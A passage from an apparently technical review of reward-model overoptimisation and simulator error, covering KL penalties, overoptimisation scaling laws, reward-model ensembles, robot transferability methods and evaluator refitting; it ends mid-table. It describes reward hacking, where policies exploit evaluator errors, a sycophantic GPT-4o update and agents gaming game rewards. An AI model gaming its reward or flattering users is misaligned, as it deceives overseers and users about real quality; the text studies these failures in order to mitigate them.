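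Early stopping also helps only if an earlier policy was worth keeping. In the experiments with the four-legged robot, even the early gaits performed poorly on the floor, so no stopping point would have produced a good one. Evolution often starts with random controllers, and the simulator's errors can mislead the search before it finds anything that works in reality.

### How a KL penalty changes the policy

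Language models usually enter reinforcement learning in better condition. They have already learned from large amounts of human writing and often from demonstrations of good answers, so there is some value in staying close to the starting policy. The KL penalty introduced earlier encourages this. For a starting policy π₀, a reward model R and a penalty coefficient β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

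π(a | q) ∝ π₀(a | q) · exp(R(q, a) / β)

This multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small β lets high scores dominate.

For an invented example, suppose 94.9% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a score and true value of 0. Another 5% are real improvements, with a score and value of 2. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, which score 4 but have a value of −2. The formula then gives these results:

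| Penalty β | Share of improvements | Share of exploits | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 12.4% | 0.7% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.0% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 41.0% | 14.3% | 1.39 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 41.0% | 44.8% | 2.61 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 6.0% | 93.9% | 3.87 | −1.76 |

The score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, but the true value peaks when β is about 0.75. No setting keeps the improvements while removing the exploits, because the formula depends only on an answer's starting probability and its score. It therefore treats an exploit the same as an improvement that is equally rare and scores equally well. Choosing the best β requires the last column, which comes only from real trials.

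### The overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in the gold-reward experiments mentioned earlier. Their policies were GPT-3 models that had already learned from human demonstrations. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons for training and validating the smaller reward models. The researchers then tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point.

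Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the initial gold reward to zero. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted

gold reward = d · (A − B · log d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. Its results fitted

gold reward = d · (A − B · d)

In both formulas, A describes the initial gain and B describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts it. The values differ between the two methods and between reward models.

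The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the second formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. The first formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at the peak.

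Larger reward models allowed more useful optimisation. In reinforcement learning, B fell as the reward model grew, while A hardly changed. Under the formula, if a fall in B raises A/B from 3 to 4, the peak moves to 7.4 times the previous divergence and the gold reward there roughly doubles.

The policy's size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

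### What the penalty did and did not improve

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence from the starting policy, a penalty raised the reward model's score but did not measurably increase gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty's only effect on gold reward was to make it level off sooner, much as stopping early would. The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They turned the penalty off in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

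Gao and colleagues' training algorithm also limited how far the policy could move from its own recent versions. This limit slowed the policy's movement from its starting point and appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty. They did not know why.

The KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much a policy has exploited its evaluator. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, so a limit that suits one method may not suit another. Some changes increase the divergence without affecting reward, and a small, targeted change can substantially alter behaviour.

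*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended this work to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Training without a separate reward model therefore did not prevent overoptimisation.

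The same study tested a correction for answer length in the training objective. This changed the relationship between divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models and those with tighter KL limits relied more on simple features such as length. A tight limit can therefore favour a crude exploit that requires little change in the policy.

Lambert nevertheless describes the KL penalty as the main practical tool against overoptimisation. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, since a penalty that acts like early stopping can still prevent a serious decline. The penalty is also simpler to leave in place than a stopping rule that depends on repeated tests.

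### Caution before online training

Developers sometimes train a policy in two stages, first offline on a fixed set of comparisons, then online by having it generate answers that a reward model scores. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious first stage makes the second less safe, even though the policy starts closer to the behaviour that the reward model knows.

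Researchers trained the language model Qwen3-14B on general preference data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Higher values of DPO's coefficient β keep the policy closer to its starting point, and the researchers compared values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. They measured true performance with exact answer checks, which were not used in training.

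To measure reward hacking, they compared both scores with their starting values:

gap = (reward model score / size of starting score) − (accuracy / starting accuracy)

The damage measure was the area under this gap over training, counting only the periods when it was positive. Damage was 31.1 at the lowest level of caution, 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest.

Sahoo and colleagues propose that cautious training narrows the policy's answers to a region where the reward models disagree, and that the policy then quickly finds answers they overrate during online training. The disagreement did rise with caution, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09.

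Other measurements do not support this explanation. After offline training, the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, at about 0.81 to 0.82. During online training, the most cautious policy's entropy rose slightly. Its answers were also the closest to the reward models' training data, although the paper's conclusion attributes the problem to answers moving away from that data. The derivation in the appendix also contradicts the proposed first step, because it implies that entropy increases with β.

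The damage measure is also hard to interpret. It excludes periods when the gap was negative, which made up most of the training. A negative gap means that accuracy had improved more than the reward model score relative to the start. For the least cautious policy, the gap fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that a starting value in the formula was close to zero.

The main result comes from three values of β, with one damage figure for each. Three unrelated figures would rise in order by chance one time in six. The online KL penalty also increased with β, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of offline caution. The study is a reason to test whether a cautious first stage makes later training safer, but it is weak evidence that caution generally increases reward hacking, and even weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism.

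### The starting policy and the decision to stop

Restraining the policy works best when its starting point contains knowledge about reality. Chocolate's modules provide some of this knowledge, as does a language model's earlier training on human demonstrations. A random neural network has no such knowledge to preserve. Even with a good starting policy, restraint has limits, because a strong penalty suppresses rare good answers along with exploits. In the medical experiment, a strong penalty stopped learning altogether.

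Choosing when to stop, or how strong to make the penalty, requires real trials. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence takes about 200 trials of each policy, so comparing four stopping points would take about 800. That many trials is practical with an exact checker but more than most robot laboratories can manage. PlayWorld, which presents a robot world model, still recommends using real runs to decide when to stop.

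A less compute-intensive option is to train a second reward model and use it only for monitoring. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one. The other model can reveal exploits that depend on chance features of the first model's training data, but it may not reveal a bias that runs through both halves, such as a general preference for flattering answers.

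Real trials also have to measure the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything users told it. According to Lambert, training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in comparison tests. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for excessive agreement. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

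## Steering the policy towards what the evaluator gets right

A KL penalty doesn't depend on where the evaluator is wrong. A more selective remedy is to estimate how wrong the evaluator is about each behaviour and steer training towards behaviours that it scores accurately, while keeping the evaluator frozen. In evolutionary robotics, the estimate comes from a few trials on the physical robot. For reward models, it usually comes from disagreement among several models, which requires no real trials but can't reveal an error that all the models share.

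### Mapping a simulator's errors

Mouret and colleagues had an unusually complete picture of where their simulator was wrong. Their four-legged robot's gaits varied in only two numbers, so they could sample the whole range with 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. They plotted the distance each gait covered as two landscapes, in which good gaits form peaks. The simulated landscape had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one.

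The two landscapes agreed in part of one peak, where many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in the simulator and on the floor, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. In another corner, gaits scored highly in the simulator but very badly on the robot. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly, and its small errors mattered most in gaits that kept the robot off balance.

The simulator was therefore good enough to find a decent gait if evolution searched the right region. Few projects could run thousands of trials to find that region, and a controller with more than two parameters would need far more. The transferability approach (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2012) learns a rough map of the simulator's errors from about ten trials.

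### Predicting disparity from a few trials

The method starts by running a few controllers both in the simulator and on the robot. The disparity D(x) of controller x measures how much its two behaviours differ. For the walking robot, D(x) was the squared distance between the simulated and real positions of the robot's centre, summed over the run. A controller with low disparity has high transferability.

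The next step predicts the disparity of controllers that have run only in the simulator. Each controller gets a short description based on its simulated behaviour. For the walking robot, this consisted of the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. Inverse distance weighting then averages the measured disparities, giving more weight to tested controllers whose descriptions are similar. In its usual form, with d(x, xᵢ) for the distance between the descriptions of x and a tested controller xᵢ, the prediction is

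predicted D(x) = [sum over i of D(xᵢ) / d(x, xᵢ)²] / [sum over i of 1 / d(x, xᵢ)²]

In the invented example below, body height is the only descriptor and the robot has tried three gaits.

| Gait | Average body height | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| A, tested | 10 cm | 0.10, measured |
| B, tested | 13 cm | 0.30, measured |
| C, tested | 15 cm | 0.90, measured |
| P, untested | 11 cm | 0.18, predicted |
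| Q, untested | 14 cm | 0.58, predicted |

Gait P is 1 cm from A, 2 cm from B and 4 cm from C, so its predicted disparity is (0.1/1 + 0.3/4 + 0.9/16) / (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/16), or about 0.18. Suppose P covers 900 mm in the simulator and Q covers 1,300 mm. Ordinary evolution would select Q, but a designer who accepts only gaits with a predicted disparity below 0.3 would choose P.

The formula never predicts a disparity outside the range of those already measured, and it gives no estimate of its uncertainty. For a gait with a body height of 30 cm, far from anything tested, it would predict a disparity of about 0.51, close to the plain average of the three measurements. The method therefore depends on testing unusual behaviours as they appear.

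During evolution, a multi-objective algorithm selects for high fitness in the simulator, diversity and low predicted disparity. It compares controllers on each objective separately and favours those that no other controller matches or beats on every objective, so the population contains a range of compromises between speed and transferability.

In the walking experiment, the team interrupted evolution every 20 generations to run one controller on the robot, choosing the one that differed most from the others, and used the new measurement to improve the predictions. Mouret and colleagues point out that running all the trials before evolution begins would be simpler, but spreading them out concentrates the measurements on the kinds of behaviour that evolution is producing. At the end, the team selected the controller with the highest simulated fitness among those above a chosen level of transferability.

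The same trials could train a model to predict performance on the robot without a simulator. Mouret and colleagues argue that this is harder to learn. A model that predicts how far a gait will carry a robot has to capture much of the physics of a moving body, and a dozen runs contain too little information for that. Predicting where an existing simulator fails, however, may take only a simple rule. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a threshold on height can identify many gaits that won't transfer.

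Their results fit this argument. They tried two models that predicted fitness directly. Both produced gaits that worked better on the real robot than gaits evolved only in simulation, but neither was significantly better than evolving the gaits on the robot itself.

### Results on two robots

Koos and colleagues first tested the method in a T-shaped maze, where a small wheeled robot had to turn left or right at the junction depending on which side a lamp had shone from. Each run used about six trials on the real robot, and all ten runs produced a controller that succeeded on it. Evolution in simulation alone succeeded in three of ten runs. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

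With the walking robot, the chosen gaits covered an average of 906 mm in the simulator and 848 mm in reality. Gaits evolved in simulation alone averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator but 411 mm in reality, so the approach doubled the real distance while giving up almost a third of the simulated distance. Its gaits also went significantly farther in reality than those from every other method compared, including evolution on the robot itself and local search after transfer. Each run evaluated 40 controllers over 200 generations but used about 11 real trials, so nearly all the evaluation took place in the simulator.

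The maze experiment also showed that a controller can transfer to the robot without being robust to changes in the simulator. The ten successful controllers solved only 19% of the varied versions of the simulated maze, which made them fragile by the standards of domain randomisation, yet all ten worked on the robot.

A controller that handles few simulated conditions, and so isn't robust in simulation, can still transfer to a real robot if the simulator is accurate about its behaviour in the conditions the robot meets. For example, a controller that follows a single, accurately simulated path through the maze may succeed in the real maze even if it fails whenever the simulated one changes. A controller that handles every simulated variant can also fail on the robot if all the variants have the same fault. The ten successes are evidence only about the maze used in the trials, and controllers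 this fragile might well fail if someone altered it.

The method's main weakness is that it avoids all of the simulator's errors, including pessimistic ones. A gait that falls over in the simulator but runs well on the floor would have low simulated fitness and high disparity, both of which count against it during evolution. The best possible gaits covered about 1,500 mm both in the simulator and on the robot, but the chosen gaits covered little more than half that distance. Mouret and colleagues expect the best real behaviours to be highly tuned to the physical robot, which makes them hard to simulate. They also describe the walking task as simple, with two parameters and many good solutions, so ten trials may be too few for a harder task.

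### Estimating error from disagreement

Reward models offer a way to estimate error without any new real trials. Developers can train an ensemble, a group of evaluators for the same task, and compare their scores. If the scores for an answer differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ from k reward models:

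mean = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k

minimum = the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ

variance-penalised score = mean − λ · variance of R₁, …, Rₖ

Taking the mean of the models' rewards reduces the effect of any one model's mistake. Taking the minimum is stricter, since a policy can't earn a high reward unless every model gives one. The variance penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the models' disagreement, and the coefficient λ sets how strong the penalty is.

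Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary that lowers an answer's reward by giving more weight to the models with the lowest scores, but pays a cost as the weights become less equal. The resulting reward is

−β · log[average over i of exp(−Rᵢ / β)]

where β sets the adversary's cost. When β is very large, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly the variance-penalised score, with λ = 1/(2β).

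The invented scores below show how the rules differ for an ensemble of five.

| Answer | Scores from five models | True value | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Adversary formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Exploits one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.68 | 1.22 |
| Exploits all five | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

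The mean ranks the answer that exploits one model above the sound answer. The other three rules correct this, but none of them detects the answer that exploits all five models.

The variance penalty also gives the second answer a reward of −0.68, although no model scored it below 1. Hahami and colleagues note that the penalty can become too pessimistic in this way when the scores are far from normally distributed. They still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because it's hard to judge the shape of a distribution from five scores. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule works best in practice.

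### Early results with reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a gold-reward experiment. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same comparisons. These models differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

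The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean of the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or penalising variance did not.

In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum of several reward models' scores or penalising their variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced gold reward.

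Disagreement among the five models helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised score. Without the penalty, training had evidently moved the policy towards answers that some of the models overrated.

These results are based on a gold reward instead of human judgement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task.

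The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary validation data. They disagreed much more about answers that a policy had been optimised to produce, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. In two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs usually gave their highest scores to different answers out of the same 16. When an answer was chosen because one model scored it highest, other models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it. So ensembles of models from different pretraining runs gave better results than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model.

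Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the minimum score worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, though Coste and colleagues had found the minimum effective. Any rule that compares scores from different models can fail because the training comparisons determine only differences in reward. A model could add 10 to every score for a prompt and fit the data equally well. A model that scored everything 10 points lower than the others would then always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the scores for each pair of responses close to zero.

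Even the most diverse reward model ensembles tested left some exploits intact. Summaries became too short when the policy was trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was trained for general quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models made similar errors in scoring these answers, so averaging their scores had little effect.

### Evidence since 2025

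Wolf and colleagues tested ensembles of the reward models from all the rounds of iterated RLHF so far. With reward models of 70 million parameters, the mean of all the models was not significantly better than the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially. By the fourth round they approached, but did not surpass, the results of the simpler method of training one model on all the accumulated comparisons.

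Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to rewards when disagreement is high either within an ensemble or among the people who label the data. The method reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other algorithms. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated control tasks, so they don't show whether the method would help language models.

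Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested ensembles against exact answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five learned judges scored them. The researchers checked whether the highest-scoring solution was correct. They tried six ways of using the scores, including two that weight the judges according to how their errors are related.

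| Rule for choosing a solution | Problems answered correctly, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Weighting that models shared influences on the judges | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Variance penalty | 13 |
| Weighting by covariance | 13 |

None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable. Averaged over all possible choices of judge, using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct solutions by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. More clearly, it considerably reduced how far the judges overstated the quality of the chosen solution. An ensemble can thus make scores less inflated without making the chosen answer much better.

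For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 solutions was correct, so even the best rules missed a correct solution on 31 of them. The model solved only 3% of problems on a single attempt, which left the judges few correct solutions to find, and stronger models might give different results. Still, this is the most direct evidence here about real quality, and it gives little reason to prefer a more sophisticated way of combining scores over a plain average.

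### Errors shared by every member

Ensembles have the same limit as varied simulators, since averaging cancels only the errors that differ between members. Let c be the error common to all the evaluators and u the error specific to each one. Suppose that these errors average zero and are independent of one another, and that the specific errors all have the same variance. For k evaluators, Afrin and Shihab show that

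variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / k

average disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1) / k

If the shared error and each evaluator's specific error both have a variance of 1, the error of a single evaluator has a variance of 2. Averaging five evaluators reduces it to 1.2, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01. Disagreement between evaluators depends only on the specific errors, so it can be low when the shared error is large. It can also be high when the mean is accurate, because large specific errors may cancel out.

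The scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose all five evaluators give an answer a score of 4. The answer may be worth 4, or it may be worth 0 and they may all overrate it by 4. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation using only the scores can tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies from one answer to another. Identifying the shared error requires an outside measurement of quality or some further assumption about the errors.

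Correlated errors also limit how much independent information a larger ensemble provides. If ρ is the average correlation between two evaluators' errors, k evaluators reduce the variance as much as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With ρ = 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5. The real figure may be higher, because that audit used another learned judge in place of true quality, and any random error in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble.

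*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies policies trained with a KL penalty against the average of several reward models. If the models' errors are unbiased, the result approaches that of training against the true reward as the number of models grows. If the models share an error, the policy continues to exploit it. The paper also shows that the loss from a faulty reward model grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with the inverse of the penalty. A shared error that does little harm under a strong penalty can therefore become serious when the penalty is weakened.

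Training reward models from different starting points is the most practical way to reduce shared errors, but models trained on the same human comparisons will still learn the labellers' biases. Sahoo and colleagues used less diverse models, fine-tuning three copies of one 1.7-billion-parameter language model on resampled data. Disagreement between reward models may also be a weak guide to error in general. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found that the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors.

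The transferability approach can detect errors that simulators share, because it measures each disparity against the robot. If three simulators had the same faulty model of friction, their predictions would match one another but not the robot's behaviour.

### Discounting hallucinated video

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot policies that train inside a frozen world model. It trains a separate network to estimate how far each segment of generated video departs from what would really happen, then reduces the reward for segments with large estimated errors.

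The training data for this network come from recorded robot actions, including failed attempts. For each sequence of actions, the world model generates a video of what should follow. Three measures compare this video with the recorded one on visual features, depth and motion, and a fourth rates its image quality without using the recording. The hallucination score H is the average of the four, inverted so that higher means worse, and lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict H from the generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the sequence, so it doesn't need a recording after training.

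If the reward model gives a segment the reward R, the policy trains on

adjusted reward = (1 − α · H) · R

where α sets the strength of the discount. With α = 0.3, a segment with a reward of 1 and a hallucination score of 0.8 would earn 0.76. A segment with a reward of 0 still earns 0, so the method can reduce optimistic errors but can't rescue a good action that the world model wrongly shows failing.

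The discount also has no effect when every segment in a comparison group has the same hallucination score. Each reward counts only relative to the others in the group, and dividing by the spread of those rewards cancels any common factor. The policy learns to avoid hallucinated segments only if it also produces more reliable ones in the same group.

To check the scores, people labelled 50 generated segments and judged 18 of them hallucinated. In random pairs of one hallucinated and one accurate segment, the network scored the hallucinated one higher 94% of the time. Ranking by image quality alone identified the hallucinated segment only 31% of the time, worse than chance, so a sharp picture did not indicate an accurate prediction.

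Chen and colleagues then trained policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and compared them with policies trained the same way but without the discount.

| LIBERO tasks | Before training in the world model | Trained without the discount | Trained with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
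| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The improvement is clear only for the spatial tasks. On the object tasks, the undiscounted policy was ahead at an earlier point in training, with 54.2% against 52.8%. On the goal tasks, a stronger discount of α = 1 raised success to 66.2%, but the researchers found this value by testing several on the benchmark. As with a KL penalty, the right strength depends on the task and takes trial and error to find.

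The team also tested the policies on a physical G1 humanoid robot, with 20 attempts per policy at each of two tasks. With the HaWMPO policy, the robot put a tissue into a box 17 times and headphones onto a stand 15 times, succeeding in 32 of 40 attempts. The policy trained with WoVR, the method that HaWMPO extends, succeeded 29 times, and the policy before world-model training succeeded 27 times. Differences of three and five successes in 40 attempts could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

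Of these methods, HaWMPO's hallucination network is the closest to Koos and colleagues' disparity model. Both learn from differences between predicted and recorded behaviour and extend the result to untried behaviour. But HaWMPO collects its recordings before policy training and adds none as the policy changes. A policy that moves far from the recorded actions may therefore reach segments for which the hallucination scores are wrong.

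### Human spot checks

A true counterpart for reward models would have people, rather than the robot, check a small sample of the policy's current answers. A second model would learn from these checks to predict where the reward model was wrong. Training would then favour answers with a high reward and a small predicted error, and people would check new samples as the policy changed. None of the reward-model methods above does this. The ensembles use disagreement among their models instead, and Arunkumar and colleagues' audit compares a verifier with known answers only before training starts.

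Afrin and Shihab have the closest theoretical result. They use two independent outside measurements of quality to bound how far an ensemble can overrate its chosen answer. On the mathematics problems, with 80 pairs of solutions, the bound was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Steering a policy doesn't require such a guarantee, and Koos and colleagues had none for their predictions, so a working method might need far fewer checks.

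It would probably still need more than ten human comparisons. A ten-second run on a robot produces a complete path to compare with the simulated one, while a human comparison produces a single preference, and labellers typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. If people prefer the better kind of answer 70% of the time, it takes about 50 comparisons to be reasonably confident which of two kinds is better. Checking ten kinds of answer against a common baseline would take about 500, far fewer than the tens of thousands that often go into a reward model.

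The definition of disparity would also have to change. Only differences between a reward model's scores have a fixed meaning, so a spot check would have to compare pairs of answers. The disparity would be the gap between the probability that one answer is preferred to the other under the Bradley–Terry formula and the share of people who actually prefer it.

The hardest choice may be how to describe an answer, because the predictions can separate exploits from good answers only if the two have different descriptions. Length would have been a useful descriptor in the medical experiment, but not with the access gates, where the padded explanations used fewer words.

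## Refitting the evaluator on real results from the current policy

Refitting tries to remove an evaluator's errors, whereas steering the policy away from them leaves them in place. Researchers run the current policy in reality, use the results to correct the evaluator, and then continue training. Roboticists began doing this in the 2000s by evolving simulators to match a handful of runs on a robot. Researchers can refit world models and reward models on thousands of real trials and so correct many more errors, provided the trials cover the behaviours that matter.

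### Evolving a simulator of the robot's own body

Bongard and Lipson's exploration–estimation algorithm, from the mid-2000s, evolves a population of candidate simulators. The candidates differ in whatever the designer is unsure about, such as the length of a robot's legs or where they attach. In the estimation step, the candidates evolve to reproduce the sensor readings from every real trial so far. In the exploration step, the algorithm searches for the movement for which the best candidates' predictions differ most, and the robot performs it. The algorithm then adds the new readings to the record and returns to the estimation step.

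In the invented example below, three candidates fit all the past trials equally well. They predict how far the robot's body will tilt during two possible movements.

| Movement | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift one front leg | 4° | 5° | 4° |
| Push with both back legs | 2° | 9° | 15° |

Lifting the front leg would probably not rule out any of the three candidates. Pushing with the back legs is more informative, because a tilt of 9° would rule out A and C. A tilt of 30° would rule out all three, and the next round of estimation would have to produce new candidates. Reward-model ensembles can't show that every candidate is wrong, because they use disagreement as a substitute for real trials. Here disagreement only determines which real trial to run, and the result can rule out every candidate.

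In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Bongard, Zykov and Lipson applied the method to a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The robot had no built-in description of how its parts fitted together. Its software kept 15 candidate models of the body and refined them over 16 physical movements. The software then searched for a way of moving forward using the best model, and the robot carried it out. The robot found the correct layout of its body more often when it chose movements on which the models disagreed than when it chose them at random. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its models and found a different gait.

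The algorithm chose the 16 movements to tell the models apart, so the movements did not necessarily resemble the gait the search later produced. This makes the final model more general, but it also means the gait could exploit an error that none of the movements exposed.

### Matching scores on a robot dog

Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar's Back to Reality algorithm takes its trials from the evolving controllers themselves. Controllers first evolve in the simulator, and the best of them run on the robot, which gives each one a real fitness. The simulator's parameters then evolve until the simulated fitness of those controllers is close to their real fitness. Evolution of the controllers resumes in the corrected simulator, and the cycle repeats. In the notation introduced earlier, the algorithm looks for the simulator s with the smallest

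average over tested controllers x of |Eₛ(x) − V(x)|

In *Combining Simulation and Reality in Evolutionary Robotics* (2007), Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar used the method to evolve walking and ball kicking for AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They report that both behaviours transferred successfully.

The method needs only one number from each real run, so it works without motion tracking or detailed sensor records. But one number may not be enough to identify why the simulator was wrong. Suppose a simulated ball rolls 200 cm and the real one rolls 150 cm. The designer could correct this by making the ball leave the foot 13% more slowly or by making the floor a third more resistant. Rolling distance is proportional to the square of the ball's speed divided by the resistance, so both corrections predict the same distance for every other kick, and more distance measurements can't show which is right. Either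 correction is adequate while only distance matters, but they predict different travel times, so one of them would give the wrong times if the designer later rewarded quick passes.

### What a few trials can correct

The main objection to both methods is that a few trials can't correct a complicated simulator. Sixteen movements may be enough to work out how a few body parts fit together, because different layouts lead to very different predictions. But contact between a foot and the floor depends on the materials, speed, angle and load, and a few runs sample only a small part of the possible combinations.

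Evolution can also change only the parts of a simulator that the designer made adjustable. A simulator with no equation for a slipping foot can match past runs only by distorting something else, such as the weight of a leg, and it may then mispredict the next gait. This helps explain why such models had worked only in simple experiments as of the 2015 review of evolutionary robotics. Koos and colleagues' transferability approach has less to learn from its ten or so trials, because it predicts where the simulator fails without trying to repair it.

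The second limit does not apply to learned evaluators, because enough data can change almost any of their predictions. The first limit still applies, and learned evaluators usually need far more trials than a simulator with a few adjustable parameters.

### Frozen reward models in video games

Video games provided early evidence that reward models need refitting, because a game's score measures how well an agent is really playing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models on choices between short clips of an agent's play, and normally kept adding comparisons of its latest play throughout training. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the agents performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely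 long rallies.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze reward models that had already trained one agent successfully and used them to train a new agent from scratch (*Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). In some games, the new agent earned a high predicted reward while playing badly. The reward model had learned from the first agent's behavior, so the new agent could behave differently and find errors that the first had never reached. Joint training can therefore produce a reward model that works for the policy it trained with but isn't safe to use on another.

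### Refitting a world model once

The best-controlled test with world models comes from *WoVR*. The researchers began with a robot policy that had learned each task from a single demonstration. They recorded runs of this policy, fitted a world model to them, and trained the policy inside it. Then they recorded runs of the improved policy, refitted the world model just once, and continued training.

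They also trained policies in world models whose training data came only from the starting policy, to separate the effect of newer data from that of more data. The results below are success rates on two sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, whose simulator stood in for the real world.

| Data for the world model | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
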